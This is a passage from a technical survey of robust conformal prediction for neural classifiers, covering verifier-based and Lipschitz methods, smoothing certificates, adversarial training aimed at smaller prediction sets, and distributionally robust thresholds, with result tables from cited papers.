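Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), a method by Jeary and colleagues, avoids noise by using neural-network verifiers. These programs use a network's weights to calculate how far its outputs can move when the input varies within a given region.

The simplest verifiers pass a range of possible values for each unit from layer to layer. Suppose one unit's value a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another's value b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the next unit computes 2a − b. The verifier computes a range of 0.5 to 1.1 for the result. But if both values depend on the same pixel so that b is always a − 0.3, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9. These errors accumulate with depth. The verifiers in VRCP's experiments track linear relationships between the values, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

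The table gives the average set size under attack and, in brackets, the coverage, for a target of 90%. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | TinyImageNet, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 1.72 (87.8%) | 6.70 (89.0%) | 38.2 (88.6%) |
| RSCP+ | 10 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
| RSCP+ with transformation | 8.36 (98.3%) | 26.4 (92.5%) | 90.6 (93.1%) |
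| VRCP, bounds at test time | 4.45 (98.6%) | 22.5 (97.1%) | 72.5 (95.8%) |
| VRCP, bounds at calibration | 5.02 (99.5%) | 23.7 (98.3%) | 77.8 (96.5%) |

VRCP has the smallest robust sets on all three datasets, but its lead over the transformed RSCP+ clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty only on CIFAR-10. Its sets are about two to three times as large as the ordinary ones, which lost at most 2.2 percentage points of coverage under the attack tested. A slightly higher threshold would have made up that loss for this attack. VRCP's sets are larger because its guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including untried ones.

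Verifiers can handle kinds of attack and output that RSCP cannot. When every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image could change by up to 0.001, VRCP's prediction sets covered 94.7% of true labels and contained 2.26 labels on average. For regression, VRCP moves each end of the interval outward by the furthest that the network's quantile estimate for that end can move in that direction. In the reward-prediction task, VRCP's intervals covered 98.5% of true values, compared with 74.5% for ordinary intervals, and were about 75% longer.

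Verification is hard to scale to larger networks. The more precise of the two verifiers took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network, compared with 0.09 seconds for smoothing. At 7.2 seconds each, 4,500 calibration images take nine hours. Jeary and colleagues expect that exact verifiers would be too slow for large networks and fast ones too imprecise to be useful.

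### Networks built to change slowly

The bound on how much a perturbation can change the score is trivial to compute if the network is built to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input does. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose weights satisfy this constraint throughout training. The score is one minus a sigmoid of the label's logit divided by a temperature T. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/(4T), so a perturbation of size ε changes the score by at most ε/(4T). Adding this amount to the threshold makes the prediction sets robust, and each new input needs only one ordinary run of the network.

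On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02, their method gave an average of 111 labels with 97.4% coverage and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies, took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels.

However, CAS is a weak baseline on ImageNet because its sampling correction produces sets containing every label there. Ge Yan and colleagues reported 59.1 labels at a radius more than twelve times as large, if both papers scale pixels in the same way. Massena and colleagues did not run BinCP, which another group developed independently, so their experiments are stronger evidence for their method's advantage in speed than in set size. Their guarantee covers only ℓ2 perturbations.

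The same bounds can be used to audit ordinary prediction sets without enlarging them. An auditor takes a separate labelled evaluation set and counts the examples whose true label stays in the prediction set even at the highest score that label could receive under a perturbation within ε. If 4,100 of 5,000 examples pass, the ordinary sets have at least about 79% coverage under any attack within that radius, with 99.99% confidence. The result holds for every radius at once, so the auditor does not have to choose ε beforehand. This may suit a user who prefers small sets and can accept a known loss of coverage.

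The evaluation set must be separate from the calibration set. Gendler and colleagues proposed a similar bound computed from the calibration examples, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof. The proof applies a result for fixed numbers to the bound, which is random because it depends on the calibration data.

### Guarantees for random noise

The two-level threshold of Ghosh and colleagues aims at a weaker kind of robust coverage than the methods above. The two definitions are:

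- Worst-case: P( the set for x + δ contains y for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α
- Probabilistic: P( the set for x + δ contains y ) ≥ 1 − α, with δ drawn at random

Worst-case coverage implies probabilistic coverage, but worst-case coverage can be very low even when probabilistic coverage is high. If 1% of each image's perturbations make the prediction set miss the true label, probabilistic coverage is 99% but worst-case coverage is zero.

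If the noise distribution is known, ordinary split conformal prediction already satisfies the probabilistic definition. The user adds one random perturbation to each calibration example, which makes these examples exchangeable with the perturbed new one. The two-level threshold adds control over how failures are distributed, aiming to cover nearly all perturbations of most inputs rather than let failures spread evenly across inputs. This is useful against sensor noise or small random changes in lighting.

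### Cheaper certificates that may sometimes be wrong

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the worst-case attacker but relax the guarantee in another way. They certify that an attack has not changed the predicted label, which is a different aim from covering the true label. A standard smoothing certificate is meant to be correct for every input it certifies, and takes about 2,000 runs of the network per input. Their proxy certificate uses only one noisy copy of the input, for example certifying the input if the top probability is above a cut-off.

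Conformal risk control sets the cut-off. It extends conformal prediction by bounding the expected value of a loss instead of the probability of missing a label. The loss is 1 if the proxy approves an input whose prediction an attack has changed, and 0 otherwise. Smoothing then extends the bound from clean inputs to attacked ones. With ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the version that uses one noisy copy per calibration input must keep the expected loss below about 2.7% on clean inputs to guarantee that it is at most 5% under attack.

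On ImageNet, 70.1% of images passed the standard certificate and 56.1% passed the proxy. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that the proxy reduced the computation for certification by a factor of 1,950. Choosing the label still took 50 runs, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. Running the standard certificate whenever an image failed the proxy raised the pass rate to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

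The 5% limit on wrong approvals is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, up to 8.9% of those approvals could be wrong, and the user can't tell which.

The result behind the proxy applies to any yes-or-no error that becomes rarer as the cut-off rises, including a prediction set that misses the true label. With ε/σ = 0.5, a team could calibrate on one noisy copy of each image for 96.3% coverage, then predict from one noisy copy of each new image. Coverage under attack would be at least 90%, averaged over the noise, provided the attacker cannot see the noise beforehand. The method would need one run per image and no access to the weights, but the sets would have to be large enough for 96.3% coverage on noisy images.

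### How much of the black box survives

The coverage proof needs the model to be a "black box" in the sense that it is independent of the calibration data. All these methods meet this condition, but they differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | What the user needs | Perturbations covered | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with transformation | Model outputs, 500 extra labelled examples | Any within an ℓ2 radius | 256 runs or more |
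| BinCP | Model outputs | Any within an ℓ1 or ℓ2 radius; added or deleted binary features | About 150 runs on CIFAR-10 |
| VRCP | All the weights, a suitable verifier | Any within a radius, in any norm the verifier supports | One verification, or one ordinary run if calibration did the work |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | A known limit on how fast outputs change | Any within an ℓ2 radius | One run |
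| Two-level threshold of Ghosh and colleagues | Model outputs, the noise distribution | Most random ones | One run |

Smoothing works with a model that the user can only query, such as one behind a commercial interface, as long as it returns probabilities and the user can pay for the queries. VRCP can use an existing network, but only if the owner shares the weights and a verifier can process the network. The Lipschitz method could in principle use any network with a known Lipschitz bound, but current estimates for ordinary networks are so loose that Massena and colleagues test only networks built for the purpose. Using such a network requires choosing the architecture before training.

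Even when the coverage proof holds for any model, only some models give prediction sets small enough to be useful. Smoothing works best on networks trained with similar noise, and Jeary and colleagues expect adversarial training to tighten their verifier's bounds, although they did not use it. Each worst-case method adds labels because the scores can change within ε of an input, or because its bound on that change is loose. Calibration can measure how sensitive the scores are and allow for it, but only training can make them less sensitive.

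## Adversarial training aimed at smaller prediction sets

The simplest way to combine robust training with conformal prediction is to train a network adversarially, freeze it, and calibrate it on attacked images. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this combination on four image datasets. Their attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the usual radius in research on adversarial defences. For a CIFAR image, this allows a total ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, about 14 times the radius of 0.125 for which RSCP+ certified coverage.

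### Training first, calibrating afterwards

Liu and colleagues first attacked networks that had no adversarial training. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then returns to the permitted radius. Because they also attacked the calibration images, coverage was maintained, but the prediction sets contained nearly every label on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On unattacked images, the same networks produced sets averaging only 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. The attack pushes the true label so far down the ranking that a threshold with 90% coverage includes almost every label.

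They then compared plain adversarial training with two later variants. TRADES penalizes differences between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked copy, and MART gives more weight to misclassified images. All the networks started from a ResNet50 that already had some adversarial training. The table shows results under AutoAttack, a standard series of attacks, using the cumulative score. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images whose top label is correct.

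| Dataset | Plain: accuracy, set size | TRADES: accuracy, set size | MART: accuracy, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.8%, 2.54 | 50.5%, 2.49 | 48.7%, 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9%, 14.3 | 26.3%, 12.2 | 27.4%, 15.3 |
| Caltech-256 (257 classes) | 43.4%, 23.7 | 43.7%, 22.8 | 44.6%, 28.9 |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 23.3%, 17.8 | 22.3%, 22.3 | 24.0%, 25.0 |

MART is more accurate than plain adversarial training on all four datasets, but its prediction sets are also larger on all of them. TRADES has larger sets than plain adversarial training only on CUB-200, where it is also less accurate. Under a 100-step PGD attack, however, TRADES has larger sets on every dataset, although it is more accurate on three of them. On CIFAR-100, for example, it raises accuracy from 28.5% to 32.1% and set size from 23.8 labels to 27.6.

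As in conformal training, higher accuracy does not guarantee smaller prediction sets, because 90% coverage depends mostly on the images whose true label the model does not rank first. Liu and colleagues also found that TRADES and MART spread probability over more labels, so it takes more labels for the cumulative score to reach its threshold.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* analyses when adversarial training shrinks the sets. It assumes that the model divides the probability left over from the true label at random among the K − 1 wrong labels. Let p be the true label's probability and t the lowest probability that admits a label to the set. The expected number of wrong labels in the set is then at most

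(K − 1) · (1 − t/(1 − p))^(K−2)

With ten classes, p = 0.4 and t = 0.1, the bound is about 2.1. If adversarial training raises p to 0.6 and t to 0.15, the bound falls to 0.2. (The paper states that t/(1 − p) falls and that the bound increases with this ratio. In fact the ratio rises and the bound decreases with it, so the two errors cancel.) The cut-off t depends on the hardest images that the sets must still cover, so a method can raise accuracy on easier images without raising t. MART's results are consistent with this.

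AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than PGD but leads to smaller prediction sets. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, accuracy is 24.9% under AutoAttack and 28.5% under PGD, while the sets average 14.3 and 23.8 labels, respectively. This is probably because AutoAttack stops altering an image once the top label is wrong, when the true label may still be in second place, whereas PGD keeps lowering the true label's probability.

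### More weight on promising examples

Liu and colleagues designed uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR) around the true label's position in the ranking. Its loss for an attacked image is

(1 + B(r)) · (−log p_y) + λ · H(p)

where p_y is the true label's probability and r is its rank, scaled so that first place is 0 and last place is close to 1. B is the density of a Beta distribution, for example with parameters 1.1 and 5. H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many labels, and λ is 0.3. The rank weights and the entropy term also work separately.

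With 100 classes, an image has a weight of 1 if the model ranks its true label first. The weight is about 4.8 if the true label ranks second, 3.3 if it ranks 20th and 1.4 if it ranks 51st. Training therefore concentrates on misclassified images whose true label still ranks fairly high, and gives little extra weight to those whose true label ranks far down, which dominate CVaR. This suits a 90% coverage target, which allows the prediction sets to miss the hardest tenth of images. When Liu and colleagues instead used weights that kept rising with rank, the sets grew from 23.8 labels to 27.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 43.2 to 48.4 on Caltech-256.

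The entropy term is a less reliable guide to set size. The earlier classifiers E and F have the same cross-entropy, and the term favours E because its entropy is lower (0.67, compared with 1.75 for F), but E has the larger prediction sets. Even so, adding the term to plain adversarial training reduced set size in every case in the table.

| Dataset | AutoAttack: plain | AutoAttack: rank weights | AutoAttack: entropy term | PGD: plain | PGD: rank weights | PGD: entropy term |
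|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 13.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Caltech-256 | 23.7 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| CUB-200 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 34.8 |

The gain from rank weights on CIFAR-100 is 19% under AutoAttack but only 5% under PGD. Some of the larger figure comes from a fall in coverage from 92.0% to 91.2%, closer to the target. The gain on Caltech-256 is more consistent, at 22% and 18%, but it doesn't extend to stronger attacks. At radii of 12/255 and 16/255, rank weights alone gave slightly larger sets than plain training, while combining them with the entropy term still gave smaller ones.

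Einbinder's loss, which aims at accurate confidence rather than small sets, did not help against attacks. On CIFAR-100, with networks trained from scratch, its prediction sets averaged 35.3 labels, compared with 33.4 for plain adversarial training and 30.2 for rank weights.

Smaller sets again came with some loss of accuracy. Rank weights lowered robust accuracy under PGD on all four datasets, by up to 2.7 percentage points. In the most extreme case, TRADES with the entropy term on Caltech-256, sets shrank from 22.8 labels to 15.0 under AutoAttack, but accuracy on unattacked images fell from 69.6% to 57.2%.

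Liu and colleagues also prove that the expected set size is at most a weighted sum of the average losses at each rank. But this bound doesn't necessarily fall when training lowers the losses, so the case for AT-UR rests on the experiments. The weights contain a constant γ, which must be large enough that the average loss at rank k is at least k/γ. If training halved the loss at every rank, the smallest valid γ would double and the bound would not change.

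### Calibrating on attacked data

Coverage under attack is exact if the defender applies the same attack to the calibration images that the attacker applies to new ones. For a frozen network, let A(x, y) be the attacked version of an image x with true label y. The score s(A(x, y), y) is then a fixed function of x and y, so the rank argument applies to it unchanged. The attack can use the network's gradients, the true label and independent random starting points.

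The attack cannot use the final threshold, because the defender did not have it when attacking the calibration images. An attacker who knows the threshold and aims just beyond it treats the new image differently from the calibration images.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* considers an attacker who uses the expected method at an unexpected strength. Let ε_cal be the radius in calibration and ε_test the radius in use. For weak attacks, its analysis can be simplified to

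coverage ≈ 1 − α − (ε_test − ε_cal) · G · g

where G is the rate at which the attack raises the true label's score as the radius grows, and g is the density of the scores at the threshold. Suppose G · g is 1.5 percentage points for each 1/255 of radius. A network calibrated at 8/255 then has 90% coverage against attacks of that radius, 93% at 6/255 and 87% at 10/255. A team that can accept anything from 87% to 93% is safe in that range. Calibrating at a larger radius moves the range upwards, at the price of larger sets.

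The experiments used two types of network on four datasets, with a single-step gradient attack. As predicted, coverage fell as the test attack grew stronger and rose with the strength of the calibration attack. For one type of network, the vision transformer, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a wider range of test attack strengths after calibration at 16/255 than at 8/255. The simple formula doesn't predict this, because it treats G and g as constants.

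A change in attack method is harder to allow for than a change in attack strength. A defender might calibrate on AutoAttack because it reduces accuracy the most. But PGD appears to push true labels further down the ranking, so the AutoAttack threshold would probably be too low for it, even at the same radius. The loss of coverage depends on the share of true labels that PGD moves past the threshold, and calibrating on AutoAttack does not limit that share. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a known attack. They used the same attack on calibration and test images, so their coverage figures do not measure this loss.

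### The nested training problem

Both AT-UR and plain adversarial training leave the conformal threshold out of the loss. A method that optimised set size under attack directly would have to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of N(x + δ; θ, q(θ)) ]

where q(θ) is the 1 − α quantile of s_θ(X + δ_c, Y)

N is the number of labels in the prediction set, s_θ is the score under a network with parameters θ, and δ_c is the attack on each calibration image. An attacker can try to make the set miss the true label or to make it uselessly large. The quantile protects against misses if δ_c matches the real attack, and the maximum accounts for attempts to enlarge the set.

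An update to θ changes the calibration scores both directly and by changing which perturbations are most harmful. The new scores move q, which changes the size of every prediction set and therefore which perturbation enlarges each set most. An exact method would need to solve all the attacks again after every update.

If δ_c is the perturbation that raises the true label's score the most, no small change to it within the permitted radius can raise that score further. The optimiser can therefore treat δ_c as fixed when it computes the gradient of the score. If δ_c is chosen for another purpose, or if the search for it stops early, the gradient computed this way is only approximate.

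### Robust conformal training

Ge Yan and colleagues remove the inner maximum altogether. Their robust conformal training (RCT) relies on the randomised smoothing behind RSCP, so it can raise the threshold by a known amount instead of searching for attacks. Each training step follows ordinary conformal training, with two changes:

1. To score an image, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to eight copies, averages their scores, and applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function.
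2. It adds ε/σ to the smooth quantile from the calibration half, and computes the soft sets at this raised threshold.

Eight copies give only a rough average, and the training threshold omits RSCP+'s allowance for sampling error. Ge Yan and colleagues also retrain only the last layer of the network. They use one minus the probability as the score because smoothing needs values between 0 and 1. Stutz and colleagues had found that this score provides too little gradient, but the Φ⁻¹ step largely corrects this. On CIFAR-10, training took about 95 minutes, compared with 50 for ordinary conformal training.

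After training, RSCP+ certifies the network's coverage by the same procedure it uses for any other network. The paper reports gains of up to 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9 times over a baseline whose sets contain every label, but only one of these gains comes from RCT.

| Dataset | Average certified set | Gain | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.29 of 10 labels | 4.36 times | The post-training transformation; RCT left the size unchanged |
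| CIFAR-100 | 18.3 of 100 labels | 5.46 times | The transformation and RCT |
| ImageNet | 59.1 of 1,000 labels | 16.9 times | The transformation and a tighter sampling bound, without training |

On CIFAR-100, the transformation alone gave an average of 26.1 labels, so RCT cut the average by 30%. But the standard deviation over 50 random splits was 15.5 labels without RCT and 1.1 with it. A standard deviation of 15.5 would fit about two splits in which the sets contained all 100 labels, with an average of about 23 in the others. Part of RCT's benefit was therefore to prevent these failures. More computation at prediction time helped even more. With 512 noisy copies per image instead of 256, and no retraining, the transformation gave an average of 13.6 labels.

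With the cumulative score, RCT reduced the CIFAR-100 sets from 22.0 labels to 20.0 and increased the CIFAR-10 sets from 2.69 to 2.82.

A separate comparison supports including the smoothing step in training. Ge Yan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that used the original RSCP, without the sampling correction or the transformation. The sets averaged 2.11 labels with the existing network, 3.50 after ordinary conformal training and 1.93 after RCT. Conformal training that ignores the later smoothing can therefore produce larger sets than no conformal training. With the transformation, however, the sets averaged 1.78 labels without RCT and 1.86 with it, so adding RCT to the transformation did not reduce set size further.

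### Training against an attack on set size

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, keep the maximum and change what the attacker maximises. Their optimal size attack (OPSA) looks for the perturbation δ with the highest value of

Σ over labels k of σ( (f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T )

where f_k is the logit of label k, y is the true label, and σ is the sigmoid function from conformal training. At a low temperature T, the sum counts the labels that rank above the true one, plus a constant. A prediction set that contains the true label must also contain every label above it, so pushing the true label down forces the sets to grow. The attack needs no knowledge of α or of the threshold, which means that a defender can apply exactly the same attack to the calibration images.

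The search works much like PGD, from a random starting perturbation. OPSA adversarial training (OPSA-AT) then alternates between attacking and training:

1. Split the batch into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Attack each image in the training part with ten steps of OPSA.
3. Compute the exact conformal threshold from the true labels' logits in the calibration part.
4. Compute soft set memberships for the attacked images at this threshold.
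5. Update the network with the loss below.

With c_k as the soft membership of label k, the loss is

(sum of c_k over wrong labels − c_y) + λ · (sum of c_k over all labels)

(This follows the paper's text. Its printed formula reverses the sign of the part in the first bracket, which would reward wrong labels.) The attack search and the soft count of labels are both approximations. The printed algorithm also leaves the calibration part unattacked, so the training threshold tends to be stricter than the final one, which Bao and colleagues compute from attacked images. They recommend batches of 500 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-100, but their hardware limited them to 200.

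The table gives average set sizes at a 90% coverage target. The calibration and test images are subject to the same attack, with a radius of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART | OPSA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 4.47 | 3.97 | 5.19 | 3.24 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 4.16 | 2.66 | 3.95 | 2.36 |
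| CIFAR-10, OPSA | 4.50 | 4.02 | 5.40 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 38.2 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-100, APGD | 33.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, OPSA | 39.2 | 32.3 | 35.4 | 32.1 |
| mini-ImageNet, APGD | 56.8 | 25.7 | 16.2 | 22.6 |
| mini-ImageNet, OPSA | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 |

OPSA-AT has the smallest sets on CIFAR-10 under every attack Bao and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100, its lead over TRADES under OPSA is less than 1%, and TRADES does better under PGD and APGD. PGD training is a weak baseline in these experiments, reaching only 48% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues' pre-trained network, trained with the same kind of attack, reached 90%.

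OPSA and PGD have similar effects on set size. On the CIFAR networks trained with PGD, TRADES or MART, OPSA enlarged the sets by about 1% to 4% more than 40 steps of PGD did. On both CIFAR networks trained with OPSA-AT, PGD produced larger sets than OPSA did. Testing a defence only with the attack used to train it would therefore have made it look slightly better than it is.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the attack and how much from the loss, because Bao and colleagues do not compare OPSA-AT with a network trained on PGD attacks using the same size loss. Replacing the exact threshold with a smooth quantile increased the CIFAR-10 sets under OPSA only modestly, from 3.11 labels to 3.37. OPSA-AT training on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 times as long as PGD training and five times as long as TRADES.

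### Certified and measured coverage

RCT networks have certified coverage because RSCP+ gives a proven lower bound on coverage under every attack within the radius. The coverage figures for AT-UR and OPSA-AT are the measured shares of test images whose prediction sets contained the true label after a particular attack. A stronger attack could cause more failures at the same threshold, so measured coverage is only an upper limit on worst-case coverage, apart from sampling error.

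| Method | Perturbations in training | Threshold in the training loss | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-UR | PGD, up to 8/255 per pixel value | None | Measured, with calibration on the same attack |
| RCT with RSCP+ | Gaussian noise and a raised threshold | Smooth batch quantile | Certified for ℓ2 changes up to 0.125 on CIFAR |
| OPSA-AT | OPSA, up to 8/255 per pixel value | Exact batch quantile | Measured, with calibration on the same attack |

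The set sizes of these methods are not comparable, because the certified radius is much smaller. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by about 0.6/255 already uses up the ℓ2 radius of 0.125. AT-UR and OPSA-AT are tested against changes of 8/255, but only from attacks that their designers chose.

A team could still certify a network trained with AT-UR or OPSA-AT by applying RSCP+ or a verifier. However, RSCP+ might produce large prediction sets, because neither AT-UR nor OPSA-AT trains on Gaussian noise.

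## Worst-case distributions in calibration and in joint training

An attacker changes one input at a time, but the data as a whole can also change between calibration and use. A hospital may calibrate a diagnostic model on last year's patients and then open a clinic in a district where people are older. The change in age breaks exchangeability, as an attack does. One remedy is to take the ambiguity set from DRO and require 90% coverage under every distribution in it. A team can apply this requirement when setting the threshold of a finished model or build it into training.

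### Robust thresholds for a finished model

The usual response to a shift is to make the model robust to it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, leave the model alone and make its prediction sets robust instead. They require coverage for every distribution in an f-divergence ball around the original data. An f-divergence measures how strongly one must reweight a distribution P to obtain another distribution Q:

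D(Q, P) = E_P[ f( density of Q / density of P ) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence that Duchi and Namkoong used to limit the weights of training examples.

Their variance formula also shows what such a ball does to coverage, if the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a threshold misses a share m of true labels under P. This loss has variance m(1 − m), so under any Q with a χ²-divergence of at most ρ, the share of misses is at most

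m + √( 2ρ · m(1 − m) )

For ρ = 0.02 and a limit of 10%, m can be at most 5.5%, so the threshold must be the 94.5% quantile of the scores instead of the 90% quantile. For ρ = 0.5, it must be the 99.2% quantile, and the prediction sets can exclude labels only if there are at least 118 calibration examples.

Cauchois and colleagues achieve nearly valid coverage in finite samples, assuming only that the original data are exchangeable. They also propose ways to estimate how large a shift to expect, and they test the method on newer versions of the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets.

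A χ²-ball contains only reweighted versions of the original data. If a new camera gives every photograph a slight tint that no earlier photograph had, the divergence between the old and new photographs is infinite. The robust threshold can still work, because coverage depends only on the scores, and tinted photographs may score much like the old ones.

Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a ball that allows for both small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases. Every score may move by up to η, and a share γ of cases may change arbitrarily. For a large calibration set, the threshold is

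(1 − α + γ)-quantile of the calibration scores + η

The proof pairs each new score with an old one so that the two differ by more than η in at most a share γ of cases. Whenever the old score is at most t, the new one is at most t + η, except in those cases. A threshold of t + η therefore covers at least as much of the new data as t covers of the old data, minus γ. With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and η = 0.002, the rule takes the 923rd smallest score instead of the 901st and adds 0.002. (The rank includes a small allowance for the finite sample.)

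A large ball makes the prediction sets large, so it helps to start from calibration data that resemble the new data. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this for a vehicle that plans its path among pedestrians. They train a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for the current traffic density, and use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball to account for the remaining difference between synthetic and real behaviour. In their simulations, an earlier planner with one fixed calibration set caused more safety violations than theirs. They also found that the robust correction was still necessary even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

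### Raising the level or adding to the value

The distinction between raising the quantile level and adding to its value also separates conformal prediction from Wasserstein DRO when there is no shift at all. Long and colleagues use both methods to find a threshold that gives 1 − α coverage for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. With n independent calibration scores, the thresholds are:

- Conformal prediction: the quantile at level 1 − α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
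- DRO: the quantile at level 1 − α, plus r = (1/f_min) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here f_min is the lowest density of the scores over their range, and r is the radius of a ball in ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the farthest that any probability mass moves rather than the average.

The conformal correction is valid for any distribution, whereas the DRO radius requires scores with a bounded range and a known positive lower bound, f_min, on their density. The DRO radius is also larger than the conformal correction in large samples. Raising the quantile level by a small amount raises the threshold by about that amount divided by the density there. The DRO radius divides by f_min instead, which can't exceed the density at the threshold. If the density is 0.5 at the threshold but 0.05 at its lowest, the DRO correction is more than ten times the conformal one.

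In return, the DRO threshold gives 90% coverage under every distribution in the ball and is finite for any n. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the conformal formula above needs 170 calibration examples before it can exclude any label. The exact calculation with the Beta distribution needs only 29.

Because f_min is rarely known, users tend to tune the radius, which removes the guarantee for the true distribution. Long and colleagues simulated 1,000 calibration scores from five distributions. Tuned DRO thresholds exceeded the true quantile by 3% to 10%, compared with 4% to 22% for the conformal formula above. Most of this advantage disappears when DRO is compared with the exact Beta calculation, which selects the 916th smallest score and needs no tuning. For exponentially distributed scores, the true quantile was 2.30, the tuned DRO threshold averaged 2.48 and the conformal formula's threshold averaged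 2.80. The exact calculation's threshold averages about 2.47.

Conformal prediction can also help to choose the radius. *Conformal-DRO* (2026), for example, calibrates it from a prescribed miscoverage level.

### Corrupted photographs and turning cars

Long and colleagues tested the shift corrections on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. They calibrated a trained ResNet-152 on 1,000 clean images and tested it on images with added noise, motion blur or fog. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest.

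The table shows results over 200 trials for the mildest motion blur. The aim was at least 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets. "Value" means an allowance of η = 0.008, and "value and level" means η = 0.002 with γ = 0.02. To account for sampling error, the DRO rows use a radius of 0.02 and the conformal rows raise the quantile level.

| Threshold | Average coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials with all 1,000 labels in every set |
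|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Value, conformal | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3.0% |
| Value, DRO | 91.8% | 73.0% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Value and level, Aolaritei and colleagues | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Value and level, conformal | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Value and level, DRO | 96.7% | 98.0% | 10.7 | 34% |

The method of Aolaritei and colleagues guarantees 90% coverage only on average over calibration sets, and it achieved this with small prediction sets. DRO did badly in the last row because the score, one minus the probability, cannot exceed 1. For example, adding 0.022 to a quantile of 0.985 gives a threshold of 1.007, which admits every label. Raising the level is safer because the quantile can't exceed the largest calibration score if the calibration set is large enough.

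Long and colleagues chose γ = 0.02 and η = 0.002 so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues reached 90% coverage at the lowest severity. A hospital would have to guess both numbers unless it had labelled examples of the shifted data, in which case it could calibrate on those instead. Even with values chosen this way, the conformal version met the aim only at the two lowest severities. At the highest severity, the best method met it in roughly 40% of trials, by including every label.

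Adding to the value works better when the score has no upper limit. In another test, the score was the distance in metres between a car's predicted and actual positions after six seconds. Ordinary thresholds calibrated on cars driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning cars, with a radius of 20.3 metres. With η = 5 metres and γ = 0.05, both the conformal and the DRO thresholds reached 90% coverage for at least 99.9% of calibration sets, but the DRO radius was smaller, at 33.1 metres compared with 36.7 metres for conformal prediction.

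### Several known sources

Sometimes a team knows which sources new data may come from, but not the source of each case. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, assume labelled data from every source, such as several hospitals, and require 90% coverage for each. They calibrate one conformal set per source and return the union. If a patient comes from the third hospital, that hospital's set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 90%, so the union does too. Coverage for a mixture of hospitals is a weighted average of their coverages, so it is also at least 90%.

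The union can be larger than necessary. Suppose that, for patients with certain symptoms, diagnoses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07 at one hospital and 0.85, 0.06 and 0.09 at another. Adding labels from most to least probable until the total reaches 90% gives {A, B} at the first hospital and {A, C} at the second, so their union is {A, B, C}. But {A, B} alone would cover 93% of cases at the first hospital and 91% at the second.

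Yang and Jin therefore derive the smallest set with enough coverage at every source. Apart from labels exactly on the boundary, it contains each label y for which

Σ over sources k of λ_k(x) · f_k(y | x) > 1

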